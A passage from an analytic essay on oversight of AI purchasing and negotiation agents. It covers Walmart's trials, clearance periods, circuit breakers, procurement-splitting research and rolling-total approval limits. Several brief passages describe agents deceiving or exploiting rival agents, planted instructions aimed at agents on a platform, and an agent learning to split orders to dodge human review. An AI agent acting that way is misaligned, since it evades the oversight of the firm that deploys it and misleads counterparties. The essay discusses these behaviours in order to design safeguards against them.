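The first trial involved 89 suppliers of Walmart's Canadian business. They sold things that Walmart uses itself, such as equipment for its shops, and Walmart had already approved them as suppliers. Before the bargaining started, people at Walmart decided which trade-offs the chatbot could make. For instance, it could offer a supplier a longer notice period before Walmart ended the contract, in return for a discount or more time to pay. A longer notice period makes a contract harder to leave, so Walmart's staff had in effect decided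 what the company should get in return for a less reversible deal.

The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers, against a target of 20%, and negotiations took an average of 11 days. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending involved and got longer payment terms, averaging 35 days. After Walmart extended the system to other countries, the agreement rate was 68%. These figures are Walmart's own, and one of the article's authors was a Walmart executive. The trial wasn't a controlled experiment, so it can't show how much a human buyer would have saved with the same suppliers.

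Walmart has since begun using AI negotiation closer to its main business. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart's AI now negotiates the terms on which suppliers restock low-margin items that the company buys often, and that no human approves these deals. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert still approves the final agreement, although the AI got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier.

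Frequent purchases are a sensible place to start because each one is small and Walmart has a chance to correct a bad term in the next order. But low margins are a reason for caution. If a shop earns 3 cents on each dollar of sales, paying 1% too much for the goods wipes out about a third of its profit on them.

### Safeguards after closing

When no human reviews a deal before it closes, the firm needs a way to catch mistakes afterwards. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest several safeguards for agents that deal with other organisations' agents. Their framework, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, was written for the Australian government and published in August.

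A clearance period is a delay between the agreement and the moment it takes effect, during which the principal can step in. In an example from the framework, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through a negotiation lasting several days, someone corrects the limit to $10,000 in the company's system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company can then only go to the marketplace's dispute process. A clearance period would have given it time to cancel, and a second check just before closing would have prevented the deal.

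The delay forces the seller to hold the goods without knowing whether the sale will stand. It also gives the buyer something like the financial option that DeMott saw in ratification. Sellers will probably charge for this option unless the contract allows cancellation only for specified reasons, such as a mistake about the agent's limit.

A clearance period is useless if nobody checks the deal before the period ends. Reid and colleagues propose that both agents issue a structured statement of the terms that the principals can read before the agents commit. Software could compare the two statements and alert a person only if they differ, because notifying people of every deal would bring back approval fatigue.

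A clearance period also makes random sampling more valuable. The hypothetical firm's reviewers check 100 of its 900 small orders a month, and the estimate that this prevents $2,000 in losses assumes they can still stop a bad order. If they read an order a week after the goods arrive, they may learn a lot about their agent but recover nothing. With a 24-hour clearance period and about 30 small orders a day, they would have to pick and read three or four orders every day, even when they are busy.

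Firms also need logs that the other side can't alter undetected. In the framework's design, each organisation signs the record of what its own agents did, and a shared identity system links every agent to a principal. The signature commits the organisation to that version of events but doesn't prove it is true. This still helps in a dispute, because neither side can change its account later.

The most drastic safeguard is a circuit breaker, long used by stock exchanges, which automatically slows or stops trading when activity looks abnormal. A firm could pause its agent if spending doubled in a day, or if the agent gave the same unusual concession to five suppliers in a row. Where agents share a limited resource, Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the exact triggers secret so that agents can't stay just below them. A firm should probably keep its triggers secret from its suppliers too.

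### When the mandate is wrong

All of these safeguards compare a deal with what the principal authorised, so they're little help if the principal authorised the wrong thing. Suppose a user needs running shoes for a race on Saturday and signs a mandate for the right model at under $100. The agent buys them for $92, and they arrive the following Tuesday. AP2's date limit applies to the payment, not the delivery, so the purchase passes every check. The records would even help the merchant in a dispute, because they prove the user approved a mandate with no delivery date.

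AP2 requires the agent to repeat the task back to the user first, which will catch some mistakes, such as the wrong shoe size. But people find it hard to notice what is missing from a list. A user who signs several mandates a week may also start to approve them as carelessly as Anthropic's testers approved commands.

Two agents can also read the same words differently. A seller's agent might take "delivery by Friday" to mean handing the goods to a courier by then, while the buyer's agent takes it to mean that the goods will arrive. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations agree on a shared vocabulary for such terms. They warn that a standard message format alone won't fix the problem, because both agents can fill in the same field and still mean different things by it.

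### A stronger agent on the other side

An agent can still overpay within its price limit. If a firm authorises its agent to pay up to 10% above the market price, a better negotiator on the other side may get most of that 10%. On the firm's $1.8 million of small orders a month, this could cost up to $180,000 a month without any order breaching the limit, and the firm might not notice, as in Anthropic's office market.

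Reid and colleagues describe how a stronger agent might exploit a weaker one. It could look for a flaw in the weaker agent, such as a habit of splitting the difference, and build its strategy around that flaw. It could also lie about its position, or behave well in many small deals and then cheat in a large one. Simulations have produced some of this behaviour, but the framework includes no estimate of how common it is in real trade.

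A tighter limit reduces the possible loss, though the agent will miss deals when prices rise. The firm could instead tie the limit to a published market price and review the average price its agent pays each month. One order 6% above the market looks like chance, but hundreds suggest that the suppliers have found a weakness. Reid and colleagues also propose reputation systems that record how agents have behaved. These work only if an agent can't return under a new name.

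### The same error in every deal

The threshold formula covers one deal at a time. Applying it to 900 deals assumes that a 2% chance of a bad deal means about 18 bad ones. That is reasonable if the mistakes are independent, as they roughly are when many different people make them. The firm then loses about $36,000 a month, and very rarely more than $60,000.

A single AI agent may instead make the same mistake on every order. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that a faulty instruction makes all 900 orders bad. The average monthly loss is still $36,000, but in one month out of fifty the firm loses $1.8 million. No single order is worth more than about $2,000, so a router that checks each order separately sends none to a human. Because all the orders depend on the same instruction, the firm should review any change to it as carefully as a million-dollar contract.

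Repetition makes an error easier to find. The firm's random checks catch an isolated bad order only one time in eighteen. If every order is bad and each check has an even chance of revealing it, three checks have an 87.5% chance of finding the problem, so the firm will probably know within a day. It can then stop the agent and cancel whatever hasn't cleared. This works only for errors that a reviewer can see. If all 900 orders are slightly overpriced and the reviewer has no market price to compare them with, the reviewer will miss the problem in every check.

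Outsiders can cause the repetition on purpose. Reid and colleagues cite a study of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, which found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for the agents reading it. One successful instruction could affect every agent that reads the page, no matter who owns the agent.

Agents can also cause trouble together without any error or attack. In another of the framework's examples, an energy supplier cuts its price slightly and many consumers' agents switch to it at once. The supplier raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all move to the next supplier. Each switch saves a customer money and stays within the mandate, but the suppliers can't plan. Reid and colleagues suggest compulsory delays before such switches take effect, which would slow the cycle. A single firm can't impose these delays on a whole market, so the marketplace or a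 regulator would have to.

Sometimes the principal even benefits. Reid and colleagues cite German petrol stations, where margins rose roughly 36% in places with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms weren't language models and had no way to communicate with each other. A station owner who checked the results would have seen higher profits and no broken rule, while drivers paid more.

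### Deals that nobody negotiated before

One reply to these worries is that no human was negotiating many of these deals anyway, so the realistic alternative to an AI negotiator was a form contract. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and Van Hoek and colleagues report that around 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation. Hiring more buyers to bargain with these suppliers would have cost more than it gained.

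This is a good argument for deals like Walmart's, but using an agent still carries risk. With standard terms, a lawyer can check one document and know what thousands of contracts contain. When an agent negotiates each contract, the terms differ, and any contract could include a concession nobody at the firm has read. If the hypothetical firm saved 1.5% on its small orders, as Walmart did in its trial, it would gain $27,000 a month. Fourteen extra bad orders out of 900, at $2,000 each, would cancel that gain. A firm can keep most of the advantage of a form contract by letting its agent vary only the price, the payment period and a few other terms the firm has approved in advance.

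The reply is much weaker for AP2's shoe example, because someone buying the shoes without an agent would normally see the delivery date and return policy before paying.

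## Splitting deals to stay under a threshold

A threshold applies to each deal, so its effect depends on what counts as one deal. Suppose a firm needs $60,000 of shelving, and its agent can close any order under $20,000 without approval. A single order would need a person's approval, but four orders of $15,000 would each close automatically. Dividing a deal like this is called splitting, and it can happen even when no one means to avoid review.

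Some people split deals deliberately to avoid review. A manager who wants a friend's company to get the work, for example, may divide it because a reviewer would ask questions. Others split deals because their employer rewards speed. A buyer with nothing to hide may do it because the budget expires in June and a signature takes three weeks. An AI agent could develop the same habit if the firm scores it on how many deals it closes in a day or penalizes it for each approval request. Sometimes small orders add up unintentionally, such as when five shops each order $5,000 of shelving in the same month without knowing about the others.

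In all of these cases, the firm ends up with a large commitment that nobody approved, but the remedies differ. The firm should investigate the manager, and it should change what it rewards the buyer or the agent for. For the five shops, it only needs to add up the orders.

### Finding the spike below a limit

Researchers can rarely observe why someone set a contract's value, so they look for a pattern in many contracts. Normally, the number of contracts falls gradually as their value rises. If people try to stay under a limit, there will be too many contracts just below it and too few just above. Economists call this bunching, and they measure it in four steps:

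1. Sort the contracts into narrow bands by value and count each band.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands just below the limit.
3. Use the curve to estimate how many contracts those bands would have held without the limit.
4. Subtract this estimate from the actual count. The difference is the excess mass.

Here is an invented example for a firm with a $10,000 limit.

| Value of order | Expected from the curve | Actual | Difference |
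|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 to $8,999 | 50 | 49 | −1 |
| $9,000 to $9,999 | 42 | 105 | +63 |
| $10,000 to $10,999 | 36 | 12 | −24 |
| $11,000 to $11,999 | 31 | 22 | −9 |

The excess is 63 orders, or one and a half times the expected number.

Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, applied this method to public purchasing in the Czech Republic. Before July 2006, officials generally had to let any firm compete for a contract. A reform then let them choose which firms to invite, as long as they invited at least five and their own estimate of the contract's value was below a new limit.

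An earlier draft, Palguta and Pertold's *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), covers more than 45,000 purchases between 2005 and 2010. It uses bands of 250,000 koruna, about $12,500 at the time.

| Type of purchase | Extra contracts just below the limit | Compared with the number expected in one band |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 581 | 9.4 times |
| Services | 501 | 3.0 times |
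| Goods | 282 | 2.0 times |

The 1,364 extra contracts were about 11% of all those that officials awarded under the new simplified procedure.

The method assumes that the counts would form a smooth curve without the limit, which isn't quite true because people like round numbers. So Palguta and Pertold also compared each band with itself before the reform. This gave smaller estimates, but the number of contracts in the last band below the limit still more than doubled for all three types of purchase. The spike in construction contracts also stayed at the legal limit from 2007 to 2010. It would have moved up with building costs if the government had just happened to need many projects of that size.

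Officials might have wanted to save their organisation time, save themselves effort or help an ally, and a spike alone doesn't show which. Palguta and Pertold looked for signs of the last motive by checking who won the contracts. At the time, Czech companies could issue shares that hid their owners' names, which would make it easy for an official to hold a secret stake. After the reform, construction contracts just below the limit became about three times as likely to go to companies with hidden owners. Just below the limit, these companies' final prices were also 8.9 percentage points higher, relative to the official estimate, than those of companies with known owners. Neither effect appeared for goods contracts.

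This is good evidence that some officials had bad intentions, but it explains only a small part of the spike. The share tripled by rising about three percentage points, so the great majority of construction contracts just below the limit still went to companies with traceable owners.

### A spike without splitting

Contracts can also bunch just below a limit without being split. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) distinguishes splitting from shifting, in which a buyer keeps one contract but lowers its estimated value. Shifting moves a contract from just above the limit to just below it, so the number of contracts missing above the limit should equal the excess below it. Splitting creates additional contracts and can affect deals far above the limit.

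In the invented table, 33 orders are missing just above the limit. Shifting those orders below it could account for only 33 of the 63 extra ones there. The other 30 might be the halves of 15 orders that would have cost around $19,000 each.

Ivars and Olave Cruz studied about 120,000 Colombian national government contracts from 2018 to early 2024. Buyers must hold an auction for all of these contracts, but the auction is simpler below each of two limits. The limits depend on a buyer's annual budget, so two organisations of almost the same size can face different ones. The researchers therefore had a comparison group and did not need to fit a curve.

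There were 60% more contracts just below the lower limit than in the comparison group, and 57% fewer above it. Because these figures are close, buyers seem mostly to have shifted contracts from above the limit to below it. At the higher limit, there were only 27% more contracts just below and 48% fewer above, so many contracts disappeared from above the limit without reappearing just below it. Buyers may have abandoned those purchases or divided them into much smaller ones, but the evidence doesn't show which.

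The timing suggests that many buyers were in a hurry. In the last quarter of the year, when buyers were trying to spend the rest of their budgets, the spike at the lower limit was almost twice as large as in the second or third quarter. The simplest auction takes about two weeks on average, the next simplest about four, and the full auction about nine.

At the lower limit, Ivars and Olave Cruz found almost no harm from this behaviour. Neither the number of bidders nor the share of repeat winners changed. Colombian buyers avoided paperwork but still had to hold an auction open to everyone, whereas Czech officials gained the power to choose the bidders. So a firm should ask what its review adds before it spends much on preventing splitting.

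### US mergers below the notification limit

Companies that plan a large merger in the United States must notify the antitrust agencies and wait before closing it. In 2000, Congress raised the size threshold for this requirement from roughly $10 million to $50 million, starting in 2001. The change affected only which mergers companies had to report, and the agencies could still challenge any merger they learned about.

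Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared mergers that the change exempted from reporting with larger ones that companies had to report before and after it. Among the newly exempt deals, antitrust investigations fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes almost all of that rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) estimates that over $50 billion of US output became more concentrated in ten years as a result.

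Small deals can add up to a large effect even when nobody is splitting a larger one. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* describes how unreported mergers between kidney dialysis providers consolidated local markets and lowered the quality of care. Each merger was a separate purchase, and no single purchase of a clinic would have looked important enough to justify a reporting rule. The study estimates that requiring companies to report every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million.

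The size of the effect is disputed. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that the rise could have other explanations and that there was little evidence about mergers the agencies would have blocked. A later study, *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, also associates the 2001 change with more deals within the same industry and by repeat buyers, but finds that service industries responded very differently from goods-producing ones.

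A missing price can also hide the pattern. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023) examines over 123,000 mergers, of which about 60% had no published value. Earlier research left these out, assuming they were too minor to announce in detail. But after 2001, mergers between competitors increased among them too, and including them more than doubled the estimate of unreported consolidation. A router that adds up only the deals with a stated price could undercount in the same way, so it should estimate a value for the others or send them to a person.

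The clearest evidence of intent comes from the drug industry. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) argue that some companies buy a smaller firm to shut down a drug that would compete with their own. They followed more than 16,000 drug projects. Among purchases within 5% of the notification limit, those in which the two companies' drugs overlapped clustered just below it, while the others, where the buyer had less reason to fear an investigation, did not.

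| Purchases | Projects that reached the market | Projects that the buyer discontinued |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the limit | 1.8% | 94.6% |
| Just above the limit | 9.1% | 83.3% |

To check whether slightly cheaper companies just had worse drugs, Cunningham and colleagues repeated the comparison at an invented limit, where the difference disappeared. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) mentions that Kepler and others also found US mergers bunching below the notification limit.

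A firm can compare people who have a motive to split deals with people who don't. If orders cluster below the limit only in departments that pay a bonus for fast purchasing, the bonus is probably the cause. If they cluster only for one manager and one supplier, someone should read those contracts.

### Do AI agents split deals?

These studies all measured people and companies, so they don't show how often AI agents split deals. The experiments on AI agents in the earlier sections don't show this either. Anthropic's office market, for example, had no approval limit for an agent to stay under.

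An agent may split some deals even if nobody asks it to. If the firm's employees created a spike in orders just under the threshold, an agent that learns from those orders may copy it. An agent may also learn to propose smaller orders if its large ones come back with questions and its small ones go through. It could also split an order because a supplier suggests it.

A firm can test its own agent more convincingly than researchers could test the Czech government, because it can randomize the limit. It could set the limit at $10,000 for a random half of its purchases and at $8,000 for the other half. If purchases spike just below each half's limit, the limit is causing the spike. The firm should also stop rewarding the agent for avoiding review. If it scores the agent on the total cost of meeting a need, splitting a purchase into four small orders won't by itself raise the score.

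### What the law counts as one deal

Lawmakers have dealt with splitting for decades, and they disagree about whether a rule should depend on intent.

The U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* bars a federal agency from dividing a proposed purchase above the simplified acquisition threshold into smaller ones "to use the simplified acquisition procedures". It is easy to check whether smaller purchases were parts of one proposed purchase if somebody wrote down the whole requirement first, and much harder if the agency discovered its needs one at a time.

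Article 5 of the EU's public procurement directive, Directive 2014/24, relies more on the result. A public body may not subdivide a purchase with the effect of avoiding the directive's rules, unless it has objective reasons. If it divides a project into lots, it must normally count their combined value. For recurring purchases, it must count a year's worth, using either the previous twelve months or an estimate for the next twelve. A city that buys $15,000 of printer paper every month must therefore count it as a $180,000 purchase, even if it did not intend to avoid the rules.

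Hong Kong's stock exchange can add up a listed company's transactions before it applies its size ratios, if they all took place within twelve months or are otherwise related. In deciding, it considers whether the deals

- are with the same party, or with parties connected to one another;
- involve shares in the same company;
- involve parts of the same asset;
- together take the company into a substantial new line of business.

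The final factor covers deals connected only by their combined result. A food company that leases a warehouse, buys six lorries and hires a dispatcher from three different sellers may be entering the haulage business, a move its board might want to discuss.

US law on cash depends most on intent. Banks and casinos must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime to "structure" transactions, or split them to avoid the report. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno $160,000 and came back with $100,000 in cash. After the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he used the money to buy cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. A jury convicted him of structuring.

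In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction for structuring by five to four. The law then punished only people who broke it "willfully". Ratzlaf knew about the report and wanted to avoid it, but the majority held that prosecutors also had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the defendant meant to avoid the report.

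| Rule | What makes deals related | Does intent matter? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal purchasing | They were parts of one proposed purchase | Yes, the agency must have divided it to use simpler procedures |
| EU procurement directive | They are lots of one project, or the same purchase recurring within a year | Mostly no, the effect is enough |
| Hong Kong listing rules | They took place within twelve months or have a link such as the same party or asset | No |
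| US cash reporting | They were parts of one transaction that someone broke up | Yes, the person must have meant to avoid the report |

A firm should add up related deals regardless of why they were made separately, as the EU and Hong Kong do. The router only decides whether a person should look at a deal, so it doesn't need to establish intent, which a criminal court has good reason to consider before sending anyone to prison. Intent would also be hard to establish for an AI agent, whose logs may not state a purpose. The firm should consider intent afterwards if it has to decide whether to discipline an employee or replace an agent.

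### A limit on the whole sequence

No rule about single orders can solve the problem of deal splitting, because the fourth $15,000 order for shelving looks the same as a $15,000 order from a firm that needs only a few shelves. Lowering the limit to $14,000 would stop the fourth order, but also every legitimate order of that size.

Armesto and Kolb make the point formally. Their delegation envelope is the set of actions that an agent may take alone. For a sequence of actions a₁ to aₖ, they require that

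(a₁ is allowed ∧ … ∧ aₖ is allowed) ∧ G(a₁, …, aₖ)

G is a condition on the sequence as a whole. It can cover the total risk, the order of the steps, whether undoing one step depends on another, and which steps the same person may perform. In the paper's example, someone has permission both to draft payment instructions and to approve payments. Each action is allowed, but an institution may forbid the same person to do both for one payment, and a program that checked the two actions separately would not detect the violation.

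The result comes from logic rather than experiment, and it leaves the choice of G to the institution. For splitting, the simplest G is a rolling total. Before each deal, the router adds the deal's price to the prices of all related deals in a recent period, say 90 days, and compares the sum with the limit. Here is how the rolling total applies to the shelving.

| Order | Date | Price | Total over the last 90 days | Result under a $20,000 limit |
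|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 March | $15,000 | $15,000 | Closes automatically |
| Second | 10 March | $15,000 | $30,000 | Goes to a person |
| Third | 17 March | $15,000 | $45,000 | Goes to a person |
| Fourth | 24 March | $15,000 | $60,000 | Goes to a person |

The router catches the purchase at the second order, by which time the firm has committed to a quarter of it. If the reviewer rejects the rest, the firm will own $15,000 of shelving that may be of little use on its own, so it helps if the first order is easy to return.

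At that point, the reviewer should ask how much shelving the firm needs in total. If it needs $60,000 worth and the price is reasonable, one approval can cover the three remaining orders. Armesto and Kolb allow a supervisor who approves a whole workflow to authorise steps that the agent couldn't have taken alone. Without such an approval, the reviewer would have to consider each of the three orders separately.

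The router has to make this check before the agent agrees to the second order, because after the first one the agent may have apparent authority to close another. The firm should tell its suppliers that the agent's limit applies to the total.

With a 90-day period, the firm can commit at most $20,000 to related deals in any 90 days without a human decision, or about $80,000 a year. The period should roll forward each day. If the total instead reset every quarter, up to $40,000 could close within a few days around April 1. A longer period gives more protection but puts more ordinary orders over the limit. The EU and Hong Kong both use twelve months, for purchases usually much larger than office supplies.

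Totals should cover other things besides money, such as customer records. If an agent gives a supplier 500 records in each of ten small contracts, the supplier ends up with 5,000. Amendments to a contract should also be added together, as under Royal Roads University's rule, because a series of small ones could make the contract much larger.

### One mandate, one purchase

The payments protocol AP2 has to prevent a related problem, in which an agent uses one permission several times. Suppose a user signs an open mandate for a pair of shoes under $100. The agent finds the shoes at two shops and sends the mandate to both. Each purchase is within the limit and passes the shop's checks, so the user could receive two pairs.

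AP2 forbids this. Once an agent has presented an open mandate, it must not present another until it receives a signed receipt showing that the first attempt was rejected. The specification also recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, which leaves less time for misuse.

This rule is weak because AP2 relies on the shopping agent to follow it. The agent is the only participant expected to run on a language model, and AP2 otherwise treats such an agent as a potential attacker. A shop can't easily enforce the rule because it doesn't see what the agent sends to other shops. The user's digital wallet could enforce it more easily, since it must issue a payment token for each purchase and could refuse to issue a second one under the same mandate.

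The rule could also cause delays. If the first shop never replies, the agent has no rejection receipt, and the rule, read literally, doesn't let it try the second shop. The user would have to sign a new mandate.

The rule also doesn't add up separate mandates. Someone who signs five $100 mandates for similar items has authorised $500 with five genuine signatures. AP2's optional total budget only limits what the agent can spend under one mandate, so a user who wants to cap the agent's total spending needs a wallet that adds up spending across mandates.

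### Several agents, several suppliers

A rolling total works only if it includes every deal. Suppose five departments each have an agent that buys $8,000 of software from the same company. No agent exceeds a $10,000 limit, but the firm has spent $40,000. The agents need a shared ledger that records all their commitments.

Even with a ledger, two agents may check the total at the same moment. If both see that the firm has spent nothing on shelving, each may close a $15,000 order, and the firm will have spent $30,000 when its limit is $20,000. To prevent this, the ledger should reserve the money before an agent makes an offer that could bind the firm, and release it if the negotiation fails. An agent bargaining with three suppliers for one order should reserve the amount only once, provided it can accept only one of the offers. Reserving it for each supplier would use up the limit on deals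 the agent never intends to close.

The same applies when an agent hands part of its task to another agent. The second agent should draw on the first agent's remaining limit, not get a new limit. AP2's current specification doesn't cover this kind of delegation, so developers have to design it themselves.

Under the EU directive, an organisation with several purchasing units must normally add up the purchases of all its units, but a unit that is independently responsible for its own purchasing can count separately. A firm could make the same exception for its subsidiaries, but it shouldn't make one for its agents, because anyone could then raise the limit by starting another agent.

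Split purchases are harder to connect when they involve several suppliers. If a firm buys $15,000 of identical shelving from each of four suppliers, a total for each supplier won't show the combined $60,000 purchase. A total for each product type will, but someone has to decide whether shelving and storage racks are the same type. A classifier that reads the contracts could suggest which deals serve the same purpose, though it may make mistakes. It is safest to keep totals by both supplier and product type, and to send a deal to a person if either total exceeds its limit.

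Two suppliers may also belong to the same owner. Hong Kong's exchange considers whether the parties are connected, but the Czech companies with hidden owners show that this can be hard to find out. A firm could bar its agent from automatically closing deals with any supplier that hasn't disclosed its owners.

### When ordinary orders set off the alarm

An aggregation rule can easily flag more orders than anyone can review. Suppose the hypothetical firm places its 900 small monthly orders with 150 regular suppliers, six with each, at $2,000 per order. If the router adds up each supplier's orders over 30 days, the total will normally be $12,000. With a $10,000 limit, nearly every order would need human approval after the first month.

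The firm can avoid this by approving an expected total for each regular supplier in advance. A person might decide that $12,000 a month is normal for the packaging company and set the router to raise an alarm at $15,000. At ten minutes per supplier, this takes 1,500 minutes once a year, an average of 125 minutes a month, or about 5% of the firm's available review time. The ordinary $10,000 limit would still apply to new suppliers and unusual products.

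A narrower definition of "related" also reduces false alarms. To identify splitting in Colombia, Ivars and Olave Cruz grouped contracts by the same buyer if they were

- of the same type;
- within seven days of one another;
- within seven days of the same duration;
- within 30% of the same value.

A router could use a test like this to decide which groups of orders to check first. But Ivars and Olave Cruz call their version naive, because it misses pieces that differ in size or come months apart. It may also flag innocent orders. Near the higher limit, the test flagged more apparent splitting among the comparison buyers, who had no limit at that value, than among the buyers who had one. Ivars and Olave Cruz think the comparison buyers were splitting contracts to stay under their own limits, but ordinary repeat orders could produce the same result.

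The firm can measure the problem by having a person read a random sample of the groups its router flags and another of the groups it doesn't. If 45 of 50 flagged groups are routine restocking, the router's definition of a split is too broad. The second sample is just as important, because a definition that flags few groups may simply be missing the splits.

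## How the automatic tier grows over time

Even if a firm catches every split order, its agent can end up closing most of its business without human approval a few years later. A series of small changes, each made for a good reason, can lead to this without anyone choosing it.

The hypothetical firm with 1,000 deals a month at first lets its agent close only the 900 small orders. Because negotiating now takes little effort, departments begin placing 600 more of them a month. Reviewers complain about routine renewals, which make up half of the $40,000 deals, so the firm exempts the renewals from review. After a year without a serious mistake, it raises the limit to $50,000. Then a factory nearly runs out of a part while a contract waits for approval, and the firm lets the agent close urgent contracts of any size, about two a month.

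| Change | Value closing automatically per month | Share of total value | Deals a person approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.8 million | 12% | 100 |
| 600 more small orders | $3.0 million | 18% | 100 |
| Renewals exempt | $4.8 million | 29% | 55 |
| Limit raised to $50,000 | $6.6 million | 40% | 10 |
| Urgent contracts exempt | $8.6 million | 52% | 8 |

The router has applied its rules correctly throughout. In the second row, the automatic tier grew without any change to the rules.

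Inflation can indirectly expand the automatic tier. As prices rise, a growing number of trivial orders exceed a fixed limit and go to reviewers, until someone raises the limit, probably to a round number. If a firm raises its limit from $10,000 to $15,000 after five years of 3% annual inflation, the limit has risen by 29% in real terms.

### Treaties and executive agreements

US international agreements have shifted in a similar way over a much longer period. Under the Constitution, the president can make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent. An executive agreement binds the country under international law just as a treaty does, but it doesn't go to the Senate.

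*The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) explains that presidents most often make executive agreements under a law in which Congress has authorised agreements on some subject in advance. These laws usually give little detail, much like a very broad mandate for a negotiating agent. A president can also rely on an earlier treaty or on the office's own constitutional powers, such as command of the armed forces.

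In 1792, Congress gave an early authorisation of this kind, for agreements on international mail. Treaties still outnumbered other agreements two to one in the country's first fifty years, according to *Laws as Treaties*. Since the late 1930s, well over 90% of agreements have been executive agreements. Hathaway and colleagues report that Bill Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Barack Obama about 5. Donald Trump sent five in total in his first three and a half years.

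Congress also lost a check on the president. Many of its laws had let one or both houses veto a finished agreement, until the Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983. Congress then deleted the vetoes from many of the laws but left in place the authority it had given the president on the condition that it could object.

The State Department sorts agreements into treaties and executive agreements under a procedure named after its Circular 175 of 1955. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006) lists eight considerations:

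- how far the agreement involves commitments or risks for the whole nation;
- whether it is meant to affect the laws of individual states;
- whether it can take effect without new legislation;
- how the United States has handled similar agreements;
- what Congress prefers;
- how formal the agreement should be;
- how long it will last, how urgent it is, and whether a routine or short-term agreement is desirable;
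- what other countries usually do.

The list has no weights or thresholds. Its first item measures stakes, and an agreement's duration affects how soon the country can leave it. But the item on past practice can make an exception permanent, because once officials have handled several agreements on a subject without the Senate, that history is a reason to handle the next one the same way. Officials must consult Congress about serious doubts, but the executive branch makes the choice and benefits from the easier route.

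The procedure also allows blanket authorisations for a series of similar agreements, such as educational exchanges, although lawyers must still clear each text. A former government lawyer told Hathaway and colleagues that the legal memo for a first science agreement with a country might be long, but the memo for the eighteenth "would be pro forma".

### Reports that nobody had time to read

Congress tried to keep track of executive agreements through the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which required the State Department to send it agreements within 60 days of their taking effect. Hathaway and colleagues sued for the cover memos sent with them and received 5,689, covering 1989 to 2017. They compared the memos with databases of agreements and interviewed more than a dozen current and former government lawyers.

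About 40% of the agreements reported between 2006 and 2013 were late. A commercial database also contained 2,027 agreements for which the researchers had no memo. Some of these didn't need reporting, but after reading a random sample of 92, the researchers concluded that well over a thousand apparently unreported agreements should have gone to Congress.

Poor filing may explain part of that gap. For example, the department had misfiled its records on the agreement that kept close to 10,000 US troops in Afghanistan. *Trade Transparency* describes a similar problem, in which the executive branch seems to have lost the texts of many trade deals.

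The congressional staff whom Hathaway and colleagues interviewed agreed that they had no time to carefully review the reports that did arrive, and none had checked whether the law cited in a memo supported the agreement. The researchers judged that almost a fifth of the memos cited laws that gave no support. Analysts wrote most of the memos without lawyers, so the citations may not reflect the department's full reasoning. But at one point in the early 2000s the treaty office had only two lawyers, who couldn't properly oversee every agreement either.

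A firm that closes deals automatically and plans to check them later could easily fall behind on the checks, because the number of deals grows with the agent's speed while the number of people checking them stays the same.

### The 2023 changes to the reporting law

Congress tightened the rules in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023, with effect from September 2023. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines the executive branch for Congress, describes the main changes:

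- The State Department must report each agreement in the month after signing and again in the month after it takes effect.
- It must explain the legal authority for each agreement.
- It must publish agreements within 120 days, down from 180.
- The rules now also cover nonbinding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy.

The 1972 act didn't cover nonbinding instruments, which are political commitments without legal force. *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (Hollis, 2026) describes how the executive branch increasingly used them to avoid the act's requirements. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the best-known example. In effect, the reporting rule for one tier encouraged another tier to grow below it.

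Under the new law, a nonbinding instrument becomes reportable if a senior member of either of the two foreign affairs committees writes to the secretary of state about it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), a senator used this power in April 2025 to request the text of an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States. A firm could give its reviewers a similar right to call in any deal for review, however the router classified it.

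But the law exempts nonbinding instruments made under defence or intelligence authorities. The Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* notes that the Department of Defense alone identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements in response to a lawsuit.

The results so far are mixed. Bradley (2024), in *Transparency of International Agreements Under the Revised Case-Zablocki Act*, saw "substantial improvements" after six months. GAO found that the State Department reported 311 agreements and instruments between October 2023 and March 2025, 90 of them late, and missed the publication deadline about half the time. The share reported late, about 29%, is lower than the earlier 40%, but the deadlines have changed, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

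Hollis believes that compliance has worsened since then. law.co's *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* (2026) reproduces a ruling in a publisher's lawsuit over missing agreements. The publisher alleges that by March 2026 the State Department had posted no binding agreement that took effect after June 2025. On 31 August, a federal judge let most of the case proceed without deciding whether the department broke the law. The department has continued to send at least some reports to Congress, including one in April 2026.

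### The case for executive agreements

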